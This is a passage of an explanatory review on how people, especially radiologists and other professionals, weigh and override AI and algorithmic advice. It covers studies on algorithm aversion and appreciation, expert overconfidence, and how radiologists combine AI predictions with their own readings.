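People's confidence in the algorithm was about the same in both groups, at 3.80 and 3.72 on a five-point scale. The groups differed in their confidence in the human estimate, which was 2.86 when it was their own and 2.53 when it was another participant's. So some apparent distrust of algorithms is overconfidence. Participants in Experiment 3 were also told that the algorithm was a sophisticated model built by thoughtful analysts, while the other participant was not praised, which may have raised the 88% figure.

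The same attitude could also look like appreciation in one experiment and aversion in another, because researchers measure reliance differently. Some experiments make people bet on a single forecaster, while others measure weight on advice, which is how far people move their estimates toward the advice they receive. If someone moves 45% of the way toward an algorithm and 30% of the way toward a person, she shows algorithm appreciation in the second kind of experiment. But her own first estimate still counts for more than half of her final answer, so if she had to bet on one source, she might well choose herself and look averse.

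The type of task seems to matter mostly when people choose. *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025) notes that people who choose between sources, or rate their likely accuracy, often prefer algorithms for objective, quantitative tasks and humans for subjective ones, and contrasts this with experiments in which people revise their own estimates. Romance is a good example. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, describe a study in which people strongly preferred human advice on romantic partners, whereas Logg and colleagues' matchmakers gave the algorithm more weight. (The matchmakers were also predicting a stranger's taste, which may feel less personal than choosing one's own date.)

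Finally, Sunstein and Gaffe conclude from the literature that people are more likely to show algorithm aversion when the human adviser is an expert and algorithm appreciation when the adviser is a random person. Logg and colleagues used ordinary participants as the human advisers and acknowledge that a preference for experts might be stronger than any preference for algorithms.

Some earlier studies also told participants less about the algorithm than about the human. In *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) gave matching information about both. In their first experiment, 211 people imagined investing a tenth of their income through either a human expert or an algorithm. Each option came with a promised return of 3% or 21%, and either left the final decision to the participant or took it away. On a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the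 algorithm), the average answer was 3.75, not significantly different from the midpoint of 4. Across three experiments with 841 people, on investing and dating, they found little sign that people are averse to algorithms by default. People cared about how much they stood to gain and how much control they kept.

This is relevant to professional review because a reviewer who can override the AI keeps the final say. If people dislike algorithms partly because they lose control, that reason mostly doesn't apply to such a reviewer.

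### What 163 studies have in common

Qin and colleagues (2025) tried to reconcile the findings in a meta-analysis, *AI aversion or appreciation?*, which pooled 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They propose that people prefer AI to humans only when they see the AI as more capable than humans at the task and see no need for personalization, meaning treatment that fits the individual case.

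When both conditions held, people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations, a small effect by the usual conventions. They preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations, a medium effect, when either condition failed.

The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives figures for all four combinations. The figures here exclude eight outliers, and positive numbers mean a preference for AI.

| | Personalization unnecessary | Personalization necessary |
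|---|---|---|
| AI more capable | +0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI less capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

People don't always want AI to do a task it is good at. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives the example of skin cancer, which AI diagnoses about as well as people do or better. People still resist AI diagnosis because they want someone to consider their particular case, but they are happier to have AI forecast a product's sales. Jackson Lu, one of the paper's authors, says in MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) that people like to see themselves as unique and think of AI as working by rote.

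The two conditions explain the data better than some obvious alternatives. The researchers tried replacing one or both conditions with how analytical or emotional the tasks were, but no combination significantly predicted appreciation.

Results still vary a lot within each box of the table. In the favorable box, the supplement's 80% prediction interval runs from −0.14 to 0.67. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about one new study in five would find a preference for humans even though both conditions held. Also, coders rather than participants rated capability and personalization for each of the 93 decision contexts. The analysis therefore shows that preferences vary with how outsiders see a task, which is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes a person's own view of it.

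The pooled articles date from 2000 to 2022, so they don't cover how people react to the AI systems of the past few years. As people come to see AI as more capable, more tasks should move into the top row. If the framework is right, appreciation will then increase much more for impersonal tasks than for personal ones.

Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation in attitudes than in behavior, which is a problem for applying their result to override decisions. A doctor may say she trusts an AI and still replace its diagnosis with her own. The figure of 0.27 combines both kinds of measure, so it probably overstates how far people's actions favor AI.

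Other work suggests that people favor algorithms more in their behavior than in their stated opinions. Sunstein and Gaffe cite a working paper by Logg and Schlund in which people used algorithmic advice more consistently in actual judgments than their answers to hypothetical questions suggested. This may be compatible with the result from Qin and colleagues, who compared attitudes and behavior across different studies and whose behavioral measures can include the all-or-nothing choices that tend to make people look averse. Either way, a survey of reviewers' trust in AI doesn't measure how often they override it.

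Language models have shown a similar inconsistency. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) found that models from 2024 rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms but disproportionately bet on the algorithms, even when these were less accurate. Newer models were much better at picking the more accurate forecaster, and they more often gave algorithms the higher trust rating.

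### How far the evidence reaches

The basic effect of the label looks solid. Logg and colleagues preregistered all their main experiments except 1A, posted their data and found an effect in the same direction on quite different tasks. Darrah and colleagues have since found it too. The doubt is whether it applies to a professional checking an AI's work.

Nearly all of the evidence in Logg and colleagues' Experiments 1 to 3 comes from online workers and students, who could win $10 in a raffle or earn a bonus of up to $1. They had no training in guessing strangers' weights and no reputation to protect. The fourth experiment included national security professionals, who did not show the preference for algorithmic advice.

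Reviewers also work under conditions similar to those that weaken algorithm appreciation. They usually compare the AI's answer with their own rather than a stranger's, and they are experts with good reason for confidence. In yes-or-no work, they also can't partly adopt the AI's answer. Experiment 3 suggests how much having one's own answer as the alternative can matter, since even laypeople with no experience of the task chose their own answer over the algorithm's a third of the time.

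Of their experiments' limitations, Logg and colleagues worry least about the lack of feedback. They point out that many real forecasts take years to resolve, and that an employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have performed. People who review AI output often get no feedback either. A radiologist who accepts an AI's "clear" result may not hear about the patient again, and an experiment without feedback is more realistic for such cases.

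A bigger gap for the study of overrides is that the advice in the photo task was almost perfect. Nearly everyone could only benefit from following it more closely, so the task can't show whether appreciation makes people accept bad answers. Jones and colleagues did give people bad answers in their no-feedback experiment, but they didn't compare the AI with a human adviser there. Their result shows heavy reliance on AI, but not that the AI label caused it.

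The same task may seem impersonal to the reviewer and personal to the person under review. MIT Sloan gives the example of a recruiter who sees ranking résumés as impersonal work that AI does better, while the applicants find it very personal. Similarly, a patient might want a doctor who sees them as an individual, while a radiologist with 80 scans to read before lunch might be glad to rely on AI. Studies of public attitudes to medical AI could therefore be a poor guide to how doctors will treat its output.

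### What appreciation would do to overrides

If people show algorithm appreciation when they review AI output, they should override an AI less readily than they would override a human colleague who gave the same answers. A hospital could test this with radiologists who agree in advance to take part, by showing them identical draft reports, some under the AI's name and some under a colleague's. Appreciation predicts that they will override fewer of the reports under the AI's name, whether those reports are right or wrong.

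In the signal detection model, algorithm appreciation means a higher override threshold, so people make few wrongful overrides but miss many warranted ones. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* warns that unreflective appreciation may lead people to defer to an algorithm even when they know something about the case that contradicts it, which would waste the private information that makes a human reviewer useful.

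Suppose a deferential reviewer has the same d′ of 1.68 as the reviewers in the earlier example but overrides only one right output in a thousand. At that threshold the reviewer catches about 8% of wrong outputs. Here are the total errors per 1,000 cases.

| AI error rate | AI alone | Deferential reviewer | Suspicious reviewer | Ideal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 300 | 277 | 200 | 173 |
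| 20% | 200 | 185 | 200 | 137 |
| 5% | 50 | 47 | 200 | 45 |
| 1% | 10 | 10.2 | 200 | 9.9 |

When the AI errs 5% of the time, the deferential reviewer misses 46 of the AI's 50 mistakes but still comes within two errors of the best possible result. Deference is more harmful when the AI is weak. At a 30% error rate, deferring leaves about 100 more errors than the ideal threshold would.

That assumes all errors are equally bad. In the earlier case, a missed tumor does 19 times as much harm as a needless follow-up, and the AI is wrong in 5% of its "clear" results. Among 1,000 such results, the deferential reviewer misses 46 tumors and orders one needless follow-up, for a total harm equal to about 875 needless follow-ups. The suspicious reviewer, whose threshold is ideal for these stakes, misses ten tumors and orders 190 needless follow-ups, for a total of 380.

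The prediction that reviewers will make few wrongful overrides is less certain than it may sound alongside the prediction that they will miss many needed ones, because people in Logg and colleagues' experiments moved at most halfway toward nearly perfect advice. A reviewer who prefers AI to colleagues but prefers their own judgment to both would still make many wrongful overrides, though fewer than if a colleague had produced the same answers.

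A deferential reviewer would also be hard to spot. In 1,000 cases with a 5% AI error rate, this reviewer overrides the AI about five times, four of them correctly. An auditor who checked only the overrides would find the reviewer right 80% of the time and miss the 46 AI errors that the reviewer accepted.

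## The case that experts discount advice from any source

A third view, besides algorithm aversion and appreciation, is that professionals override algorithms because they overrate their own judgment, and that they would dismiss a colleague's advice just as readily. The main evidence is the fourth experiment by Logg and colleagues, who gave national security professionals and laypeople the same advice, labelled as coming from either an algorithm or people.

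### Seventy national security professionals

A US government employee who worked in national security shared the survey with email lists in that field. Seventy people from the lists took part, most of them government staff or contractors, and 301 online workers served as a comparison group. Everyone guessed the weight of the man in the photo and estimated the probabilities of three events, before and after seeing advice. Advice labeled as human was attributed to one other person for the photo and to the average of the entrants in a forecasting tournament for the events.

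The researchers scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which measures the error of a probability. If someone gives an event an 80% chance and it happens, they were off by 0.2 on the chance that it would happen and by 0.2 on the chance that it wouldn't. Squaring both errors and adding them gives a score of 0.08. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 2, and a 50% forecast scores 0.5 whether or not the event happens.

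| Question | Advice | Outcome | Advice's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does the man weigh? | 163 pounds | 164 pounds | (not a probability) |
| Will Tesla deliver over 80,000 electric cars in 2016? | 20% | No (76,230) | 0.08 |
| Will a North American country, the EU or an EU member impose sanctions over a cyberattack or cyber espionage by the end of 2016? | 12% | Yes, on December 29 | 1.55 |
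| Will the UK formally begin leaving the EU before July 2017? | 54% | Yes, on March 29 | 0.42 |

The professionals gave advice much less weight than laypeople did, a difference of 0.60 standard deviations. They moved their forecasts less than 30% of the way toward the advice, the shift typical in research on advice. Laypeople again gave more weight to the algorithm, while the professionals heavily discounted both sources. The two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate when the advice was labeled as human, but the laypeople's were more accurate when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm. Logg and colleagues chart each group's average weights and Brier scores without printing the numbers.

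Logg and colleagues conclude that ignoring the algorithm cost the professionals accuracy. But someone who adopted all three forecasts exactly would have averaged 0.68, which is worse than saying 50% every time, because of the sanctions question. The 12% forecast on that question could have been reasonable even though the event happened, since such events should happen about one time in eight, but following it usually made people less accurate there. Whether the advice helped someone overall depended on their initial forecasts. With only three outcomes, one surprise can decide which group looks more accurate, so the finding about weight is much more secure than the finding about accuracy.

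The sample is a problem for both. The professionals chose to answer an emailed survey, 67 of the 70 were men, and they were seven years older than the laypeople on average. They rated how often they forecast at work at only 3.73 on a scale from 1 (barely ever) to 7 (several times a day), compared with 2.29 for laypeople. The analysis of how much weight they gave the advice covered only the 61 who finished every task, or about 30 per label if the groups were even, which is too few to rule out a mild preference for either source. It also pooled the four tasks, so it doesn't show whether the professionals discounted advice more on geopolitics, which they knew about, than on a stranger's weight.

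### Knowing more and doing worse

People tend to give their own opinion more weight than an equally good one from someone else, a habit psychologists call egocentric discounting. Logg and colleagues cite studies in which people discounted advice less when they had paid for it, when they heard that the adviser was an expert, or when several advisers had contributed. But people who are experts themselves seem to discount advice more. In one study that Logg and colleagues cite, practicing attorneys who estimated jury verdicts were less likely than law students to give weight to a second opinion.

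*Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task* (Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, 1986) is the classic demonstration with a formula. The researchers quizzed participants on the rules of baseball, then asked them which of three players had won the Most Valuable Player award in each of 19 years. Participants saw each player's batting average, home runs, runs batted in and team standing, and were told that always picking the player from the highest-placed team would be right about 75% of the time. People who had done badly on the quiz relied on the rule more and got more answers right than people who had done well, but the knowledgeable group was more confident.

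Two decades later, one of the three returned to the question in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* (Sieck and Arkes, 2005), which points out that this evidence is only a correlation. The same is true of a study it cites, in which professional financial analysts relied less on a forecasting aid the more confident they had been beforehand. Professionals might neglect such aids for reasons other than overconfidence. When an accurate formula for diagnosing heart disease became optional in one emergency room, doctors used it on only 2.8% of patients. They may have been overconfident, but they may also have found the formula a nuisance or felt that letting it decide would be neglecting their duty.

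An experiment can separate these possibilities by changing people's confidence and seeing whether their use of the aid changes. Sieck and Arkes asked participants to predict from five facts whether a prospective juror favored physician-assisted suicide. An equation that got 77% right was available, but participants seldom looked at it, predicted less accurately than it did and were highly overconfident. Telling them the right answer after each case did not reduce their overconfidence, and neither did a first attempt at showing them how their confidence compared with their accuracy. A stronger version of that feedback did reduce it, and those who received it used the equation more and made better predictions. If duty or distaste had kept people from using the equation, correcting their confidence should have made little difference.

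*The illusion of knowledge* (2007) shows the reverse. Basketball fans who knew the names of the teams were more confident in their predictions than fans who had only the statistics, but they relied less on the statistics. This made them less accurate, as did their tendency to back familiar teams against the odds. In an experiment with real bets, knowing the names cost them money.

The participants in these studies were students and sports fans, so there is better evidence for the mechanism than for its role in professional work. Overconfidence may also be only part of the mechanism. Logg and colleagues cite research in which people followed an intuition even though they recognized that another answer was more likely to be right. Many participants in the 2015 airline study similarly bet on themselves. People who already recognize the better answer don't need to be told how good the algorithm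 is.

### Does the AI label matter to doctors?

If professionals discount all advice, its stated source should make little difference to them. The most direct recent test is a randomized study of internal medicine faculty, reported in October in *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026). The doctors rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists, and they adopted its recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed it came from.

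This is good evidence against a special dislike of machines among doctors, particularly because the human alternative was a specialist rather than a random stranger. It doesn't show that doctors discount advice, because equal adoption could mean either that they ignored both sources equally or that they followed both faithfully. Only ignoring both would support the third view. Doctors also normally want help in a consultation, whereas a reviewer who has already reached a diagnosis and then sees the AI disagree has more to defend.

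Other evidence points to a penalty for AI in particular. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), experts rated AI-written medical answers significantly higher when they didn't know the source. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed psychologists and psychotherapists compared advice without knowing who wrote it. They preferred the AI's advice overall, yet nearly 94% preferred the advice they believed an expert had written. But they were guessing at authorship, and some may have guessed "expert" because they liked the advice.

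*Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* examined both how people decide whether to accept advice and what they decide. In two experiments, participants took longer over AI advice than over human advice. The researchers fitted a model in which people gather evidence until they have enough to answer. The results indicated that participants were more cautious with AI advice, wanting more evidence before either agreeing or disagreeing with it. They agreed with the AI less often only on difficult cases in the second experiment.

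In 2026, Medical Economics and the medical reference service epocrates both reported a much stronger claim from the journal JAMA, that algorithm aversion appears in about 75% of studies on algorithmic advice and is strongest among highly trained experts. If so, experts' overrides would depend a lot on the advice coming from a machine. But Medical Economics describes aversion as distrusting and overriding algorithmic advice even after hearing that it is more accurate, and a doctor who ignores everyone's advice also fits that description. Only a comparison with human advice can show whether experts are reacting to the machine. The 75% figure also doesn't measure how large the effect is in any of the studies.

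### Senior and junior doctors

Whatever the cause, more experienced doctors seem more willing to reject AI advice. *Exploring the Role of AI in Managing Treatment Recommendations for Lymphedema* reports a survey of 67 clinicians in which resident doctors rated their trust in ChatGPT's answers at 6.5 on average and board-certified doctors rated theirs at 5.4.

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* has the more useful data because it recorded what doctors did. They diagnosed ear diseases from images, then saw an AI's diagnosis and could change their own. Here are the 499 cases in which their first diagnosis differed from the AI's.

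| Group | Disagreements | Kept or chose another answer | Right after rejecting the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otology professors | 76 | 26 (34%) | 11 of 26 (42%) |
| Senior residents | 187 | 30 (16%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |
| Junior residents | 236 | 48 (20%) | 8 of 48 (17%) |

The professors rejected the AI's answer about twice as often as the senior residents, but they were no more likely to be right when they did. Up to 15 of their 26 rejections were wrongful overrides, or fewer if the AI was also wrong in some of those cases. Experience helped, since both groups were right far more often after a rejection than the junior residents were. There were so few rejections that a handful of cases could change the comparison between professors and senior residents.

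The same figures count against the view that experts disregard all advice. Even the professors switched to the AI's diagnosis in two-thirds of disagreements, so they took advice much more readily than the national security professionals did. A doctor may recognize the right diagnosis in an image of an eardrum once someone points it out, but a forecast about sanctions can't be checked that way. The study had no human adviser, so it can't show whether the professors would have deferred more often to a colleague.

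### When an expert should discount advice

Experts are sometimes right to give advice little weight. Under the earlier rule for combining two estimates, a weight below 0.3 on the advice is right if the expert's typical error is less than about two-thirds of the adviser's. Some experts have such an advantage. According to Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, experience produces real expertise only when the task is predictable and people get immediate, accurate feedback. For example, Sieck and Arkes cite a study in which expert bridge players judged their chances of making a contract extremely well, while less experienced players were overconfident. Many reviewers of AI output get slow feedback or none, so years on the job are weak evidence of similar expertise.

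Private information is a better reason to discount an algorithm's advice, but only if the information is missing from its inputs. A doctor who lowers a risk score because the patient is young counts age twice if the formula already uses it.

Experts often feel that they have such a reason when they don't. Sieck and Arkes describe a doctor who is right 74% of the time and an aid that is right 87% of the time. The doctor can accept both figures and still wonder whether this patient is one of the aid's failures. On a yes-or-no question, if the two make their mistakes independently, the chance that the aid is right when they disagree is

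(0.87 × 0.26) / (0.87 × 0.26 + 0.13 × 0.74) ≈ 0.70.

So without more information, the doctor should defer in every disagreement, even though about three in ten of those decisions will be wrong.

A reviewer can have valuable private information and still increase the total number of errors. Suppose an AI makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 yes-or-no cases, 20 of them because it lacks facts that only the reviewer knows. Overriding the AI in only those 20 cases leaves 30 errors. Now suppose the reviewer also overrides it in 100 other cases, with no private information, and the AI was right in 70 of them. These overrides correct the remaining 30 mistakes but add 70 new ones, so the total rises to 70. The reviewer can truthfully claim to have corrected 50 mistakes, including 20 that no algorithm could have caught, but there would have been only 50 errors without the review.

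### Why the cause of the overrides matters

If doctors override an AI because they dislike machines, a hospital could try to make it more likeable, perhaps by giving it a friendlier manner or presenting its conclusions the way a colleague would. But this won't help if doctors override the AI because they overrate themselves, since they would discount a colleague's advice too. The hospital would then do better to address their confidence in their own answers, as Sieck and Arkes's third experiment did.

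Correcting overconfidence with feedback may be harder with experts than with students. *Expertise as a Liability?*, a Rutgers paper, describes six studies, with data on chief financial officers' stock market predictions and baseball umpires' calls. Experts were more likely than novices to make overconfident predictions after hearing that they had been wrong. A senior radiologist who learns that one override was wrongful might become more certain about the next.

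If overconfidence causes overrides, they should be concentrated where reviewers feel most expert, rather than in bursts after the AI's visible mistakes. In the proposed test with identical draft reports, radiologists who discount all advice should override the drafts equally often whether they are attributed to the AI or to a colleague, while radiologists who dislike machines should override more of those attributed to the AI. A hospital's ordinary override log can't be used to tell these two explanations apart, because it contains no drafts from colleagues to compare with the AI's.

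## How radiologists misweight AI predictions

Aversion, appreciation and the discounting of all advice each push a reviewer toward overriding either too much or too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) describe an error that can cause both. From an experiment with 227 radiologists, they concluded that the main problem was how the radiologists combined the AI's evidence with their own. The same radiologist could dismiss a useful prediction and, on the next X-ray, follow one that added almost nothing to what they had already seen.

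### A better AI that didn't make radiologists better

The radiologists read chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford's healthcare system. Most of them worked for companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals, and 33 were staff at a hospital group in Vietnam. They estimated the probability of each of several findings and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. They saw either the X-ray alone or the X-ray with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and was never given clinical histories, so radiologists who saw the history had private information.

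The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. Most such findings have no definitive test, so five chest specialists at Mount Sinai read every case. A finding counted as present if the average probability the specialists assigned to it was above 50%.

By that standard, the AI was better than 78% of the radiologists at ranking cases from least to most likely to have a finding. A formula that combined its predictions with a radiologist's own was better than 86% of them, so using both could help. When the radiologists could see the AI's predictions, the average gap between their estimates and those predictions shrank by 18%, but their estimates came no closer on average to the specialists' verdicts. Seeing the clinical history brought their estimates 4% closer to those verdicts.

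The 78% figure depends heavily on who sets the standard. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the five specialists with the average opinion of the other participants, the AI beat only 43–48% of the radiologists. The two standards agreed on about 89% of cases, so the AI's rank depends on the small number of cases where they differed. On average, showing radiologists the AI's predictions ranged from slightly helpful to slightly harmful, depending on the standard.

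That average is small because gains and losses cancel out. The predictions helped when the AI gave a finding a very low probability and did harm when the probability was in the middle of the scale. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident that nothing was there. Someone who combines evidence correctly can't lose on average from seeing an extra prediction, since they could always ignore it. So the harm from the mid-range predictions means the radiologists were making some kind of mistake.

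### Two ways to misread a prediction

Agarwal and colleagues describe the mistake with a modified version of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. The rule works with odds, so a probability of 20% becomes odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The AI's prediction carries a likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely that prediction is when the finding is present as when it is absent. Multiplying the odds by the ratio gives the new odds. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and each term then gets a weight:

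final log-odds = b × (log of the AI's likelihood ratio) + d × (log-odds from one's own reading).

A radiologist who updates correctly gives a weight of 1 to both the AI prediction (b) and their own assessment (d). Agarwal and colleagues call it automation neglect when b is smaller than d and automation bias when b is larger.

The other mistake, which Agarwal and colleagues call signal dependence neglect, is using the likelihood ratio for the AI's prediction on its own, as if the prediction were independent of the radiologist's reading. Both are based on the same image and may reflect the same shadow, in which case the prediction partly repeats what the radiologist already knows. The correct ratio for the formula is the one for whatever the AI adds to the radiologist's reading.

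Suppose a radiologist estimates a 20% probability that a finding is present, and reports a finding only when the probability is above 50%. The AI then flags the finding, and its prediction has a likelihood ratio of 8. (If about 15% of cases have a finding, as in the experiment, that corresponds to an AI probability of a little under 60%.) How much the radiologist should raise the estimate depends on how much of the AI's evidence is new.

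| What the AI really adds | How the radiologist updates | Final estimate | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of 8 (all new) | Correctly | 67% | Present |
| Ratio of 8 (all new) | Gives the AI half weight (b = 0.5) | 41% | Absent |
| Ratio of 2 (mostly shared) | Correctly | 33% | Absent |
| Ratio of 2 (mostly shared) | Treats it as a ratio of 8 | 67% | Present |

In the second row, the radiologist overrides a flag that the evidence supports, and two out of three such overrides are wrongful. In the last row, the radiologist accepts a flag that the evidence doesn't support, and two out of three such acceptances are missed overrides. Changing the threshold can't fix both rows, because the radiologist's final estimate is too low in the second row and too high in the last.

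The decision to order a follow-up also depends on where the threshold is set, here 50%. In the experiment, the typical radiologist's recommendations implied that a missed finding was about twice as bad as a false alarm, which puts the threshold at about a third. At that threshold, a radiologist who gave the AI half weight and arrived at a probability of 41% would still order the follow-up.

### Why underweighting alone does no harm

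If the radiologist in the example gives the AI's evidence any weight between 0 and 1, their estimate falls between 20% and 67%. If the underweighted evidence moves the estimate across 50%, the fully weighted evidence would too. So whenever the AI changes this radiologist's decision, the new decision is the better-supported one. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, in general, someone who gives their own reading its proper weight (d = 1) and whose only error is underweighting the AI loses some of its benefit but never makes a worse-supported decision than they would have made without it.

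They can still do much worse than the AI alone. In the example, the flag changes the report only if b exceeds two-thirds. Below that, the radiologist makes the same wrongful overrides as someone who never looked at the prediction.

The guarantee no longer holds if the person gives the AI too much weight, because they may then cross the decision threshold when the full evidence wouldn't justify it. It also doesn't hold if they neglect the overlap, whatever weights they use. Strictly, it can also fail when d isn't exactly 1. For example, if a doctor orders follow-up above 10%, has an estimate of 8%, and has a d of 0.88, a prediction that carries no evidence either way would still raise the estimate to just over 10%.

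### The weights radiologists used

To estimate the weights, Agarwal and colleagues used data from the 68 radiologists who had read the same patients both with and without the AI. Each radiologist's own log-odds came from the readings without the AI. A machine-learning model estimated how much evidence each AI prediction carried, either by itself or beyond what the radiologist had already seen. The researchers compared three accounts of the radiologists' behavior, using a statistic that is lower when an account fits better.

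| What radiologists take into account | b | d | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, they treat the two readings as independent | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.3 |
| Overlap on the finding in question | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.2 |
| Overlap across all the patient's findings | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.3 |

The explanation that radiologists ignore the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own reading fits far better than the others. Under this explanation, they give the AI's evidence about a quarter of full weight and their own reading nearly full weight.

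With these weights, the radiologist in the earlier example, who starts at 20% and sees a flag with a ratio of 8, ends up at about 34%. If the AI's evidence is all new, the right answer is 67%, and the radiologist has badly underreacted. If the AI adds only a ratio of 2, the right answer is 33%, and the two mistakes have nearly canceled out.

These errors don't always cancel, because radiologists who neglect the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own can move their estimates in the wrong direction. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of an opacity at 40% and the AI puts it at 30%, when 15% of patients have one. If both are reacting to the same patch on the image, the AI's lower figure is a reason for the radiologist to lower their estimate a little. But a radiologist who treats the AI's prediction as independent evidence will raise their estimate, because 30% is twice the usual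 rate. With the estimated weights, they end at about 47%, higher than either initial estimate. In the data, seeing an AI prediction between 20% and 60% raised radiologists' estimates on average, although correct updating would have lowered them.

Agarwal and colleagues also grouped the readings by how neglecting the overlap should affect the radiologist's estimate. In 25% of readings, it should move the estimate in the right direction and no further than the evidence warrants, and the AI brought these estimates 9.5 points closer to the standard on a 100-point scale. In 23%, it should move the estimate in the wrong direction, and these estimates got 4.2 points worse. In the remaining 52%, it should move the estimate in the right direction but too far, which can help or hurt, and these estimates got 3.2 points worse. Averaged across all readings, the effects come to roughly zero, which matches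 the average result.

The fitted model correctly predicts the direction of the change in all three groups but not its size. It predicts a gain of 1.8 points where the radiologists gained 9.5. Part of the difference may be chance, because the grouping depends on the readings without AI. Someone whose first reading of a case was unusually bad will tend to do better on another reading, with or without help. The same caution applies to the finding that AI harmed confident radiologists, but not to the harm from middling predictions, since the AI's prediction for a case never changes.

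### How firm the estimates are

The evidence that radiologists ignore the overlap is stronger than the evidence that they underweight the AI. When a radiologist reports a 5% probability, the finding may be present in 10% of such cases, and the estimates above don't correct for this. When Agarwal and colleagues corrected each radiologist's own readings before estimating the weights, b rose to 0.60 and d fell to 0.64. The two weights are then nearly equal, so automation neglect, as they define it, almost disappears. The model in which radiologists ignore the overlap still fitted much better than the alternatives, though every model fitted worse than before the correction.

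With the corrected weights, the radiologist in the example ends at 59% instead of 34% and accepts the AI's flag. This avoids a wrongful override if the AI's evidence is all new, but results in a missed override if most of that evidence is shared.

The formula may also be wrong. It implies that the same evidence moves an unsure person further than a confident one. For example, a ratio of 3 takes someone from 50% to 75%, but only from 5% to 14%. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, laypeople judging whether faces were over 21 instead moved most when the AI contradicted something they had been nearly sure about. Two other rules, in which people move part of the way toward a belief that agrees with the AI, predicted the group's answers better. These results may not apply to the radiologists, who saw a probability rather than only a verdict such as "more likely over 21". Agarwal and colleagues tried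 a more flexible formula on their own data, and the line between reporting and not reporting a finding stayed in nearly the same place.

The weights also don't show why the radiologists relied on the AI so little. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a mistaken idea of the AI. Someone who believes the AI is much less accurate than it is should give it a low weight. Simple ignorance is a less likely explanation because the radiologists had seen a summary of the AI's performance and 50 example predictions before they started, and only 16% of those surveyed afterward thought it inaccurate. But a person can think an AI accurate and still misjudge how much a prediction of 35% should count.

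The experiment also had no human adviser, so a b of 0.26 could come from a dislike of algorithms or from a habit of discounting everyone's advice, as the national security professionals did. This ambiguity doesn't affect the claim about overlap, because neither attitude explains why someone would raise an estimate when the evidence calls for lowering it.

### When one mistake protects against the other

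If people both underweight the AI and count shared evidence twice, correcting only the underweighting could make their judgments worse. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) work out when this happens in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. In their model, a person and an AI each have pieces of evidence about a yes-or-no question. The overlap is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The person ignores the overlap and gives the AI some fraction of full weight.

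For such a person, a more capable AI can lower accuracy if the overlap is greater than 1 minus half the fraction of full weight they give the AI. That threshold is 50% for someone who gives the AI full weight and about 86% for someone who gives it 0.285 of full weight.

Kong and colleagues estimated the 0.285 figure from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. The radiologists' figure is similar, at 0.26, though the two don't measure quite the same thing. AI help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but GPT-4o alone would have done better than people working with it. Kong and colleagues calculate that correcting people's trust would add about 2.6 points with GPT-4o and almost nothing with Llama. The overlap in these data was too small to tell much about whether people noticed it.

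Double counting often costs less than the AI's new evidence is worth. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a formula for estimates of a number. If T is the total precision of what everyone knows (precision is one divided by the variance), τ is the AI's precision and λ is the overlap, a person who ignores the overlap has an expected squared error of

1/T + 2λτ/T².

If the background information has a precision of 1 and the person and the AI each have a precision of 4, the person alone has an expected error of 1/5, or 0.20. With the AI's help, the error falls to 1/9, or 0.11, if their information doesn't overlap, and to 0.16 if the overlap is one half. The AI increases the error only when the overlap passes 0.9, and even with complete overlap the error is just 0.21. Reviewers who can't judge the overlap may therefore still benefit from an AI if it adds enough independent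 evidence.

### Which radiologists gain

The averages hide large differences between radiologists. On the two main findings, 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI and the rest did not. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) looked for what distinguished the two groups, using 140 radiologists from the same experiment and 15 findings. The AI's effect on a radiologist's average error ranged from a 1.3-point increase to a 1.4-point decrease on a 100-point scale. Without AI, average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points.

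Neither years of experience, specialization in chest radiology, nor previous use of AI tools predicted who would benefit from AI. This weakens any simple claim that senior doctors handle AI worse, although Yu and colleagues measured changes in accuracy, not how often people rejected the AI.

Weak radiologists didn't reliably gain more than strong ones either. They appear to gain more when the same cases are used to measure both skill and improvement, but this is the effect of chance described above, in which a bad first reading makes the next one look like progress. When Yu and colleagues used separate cases for the two measurements, the relationship was no longer significant.

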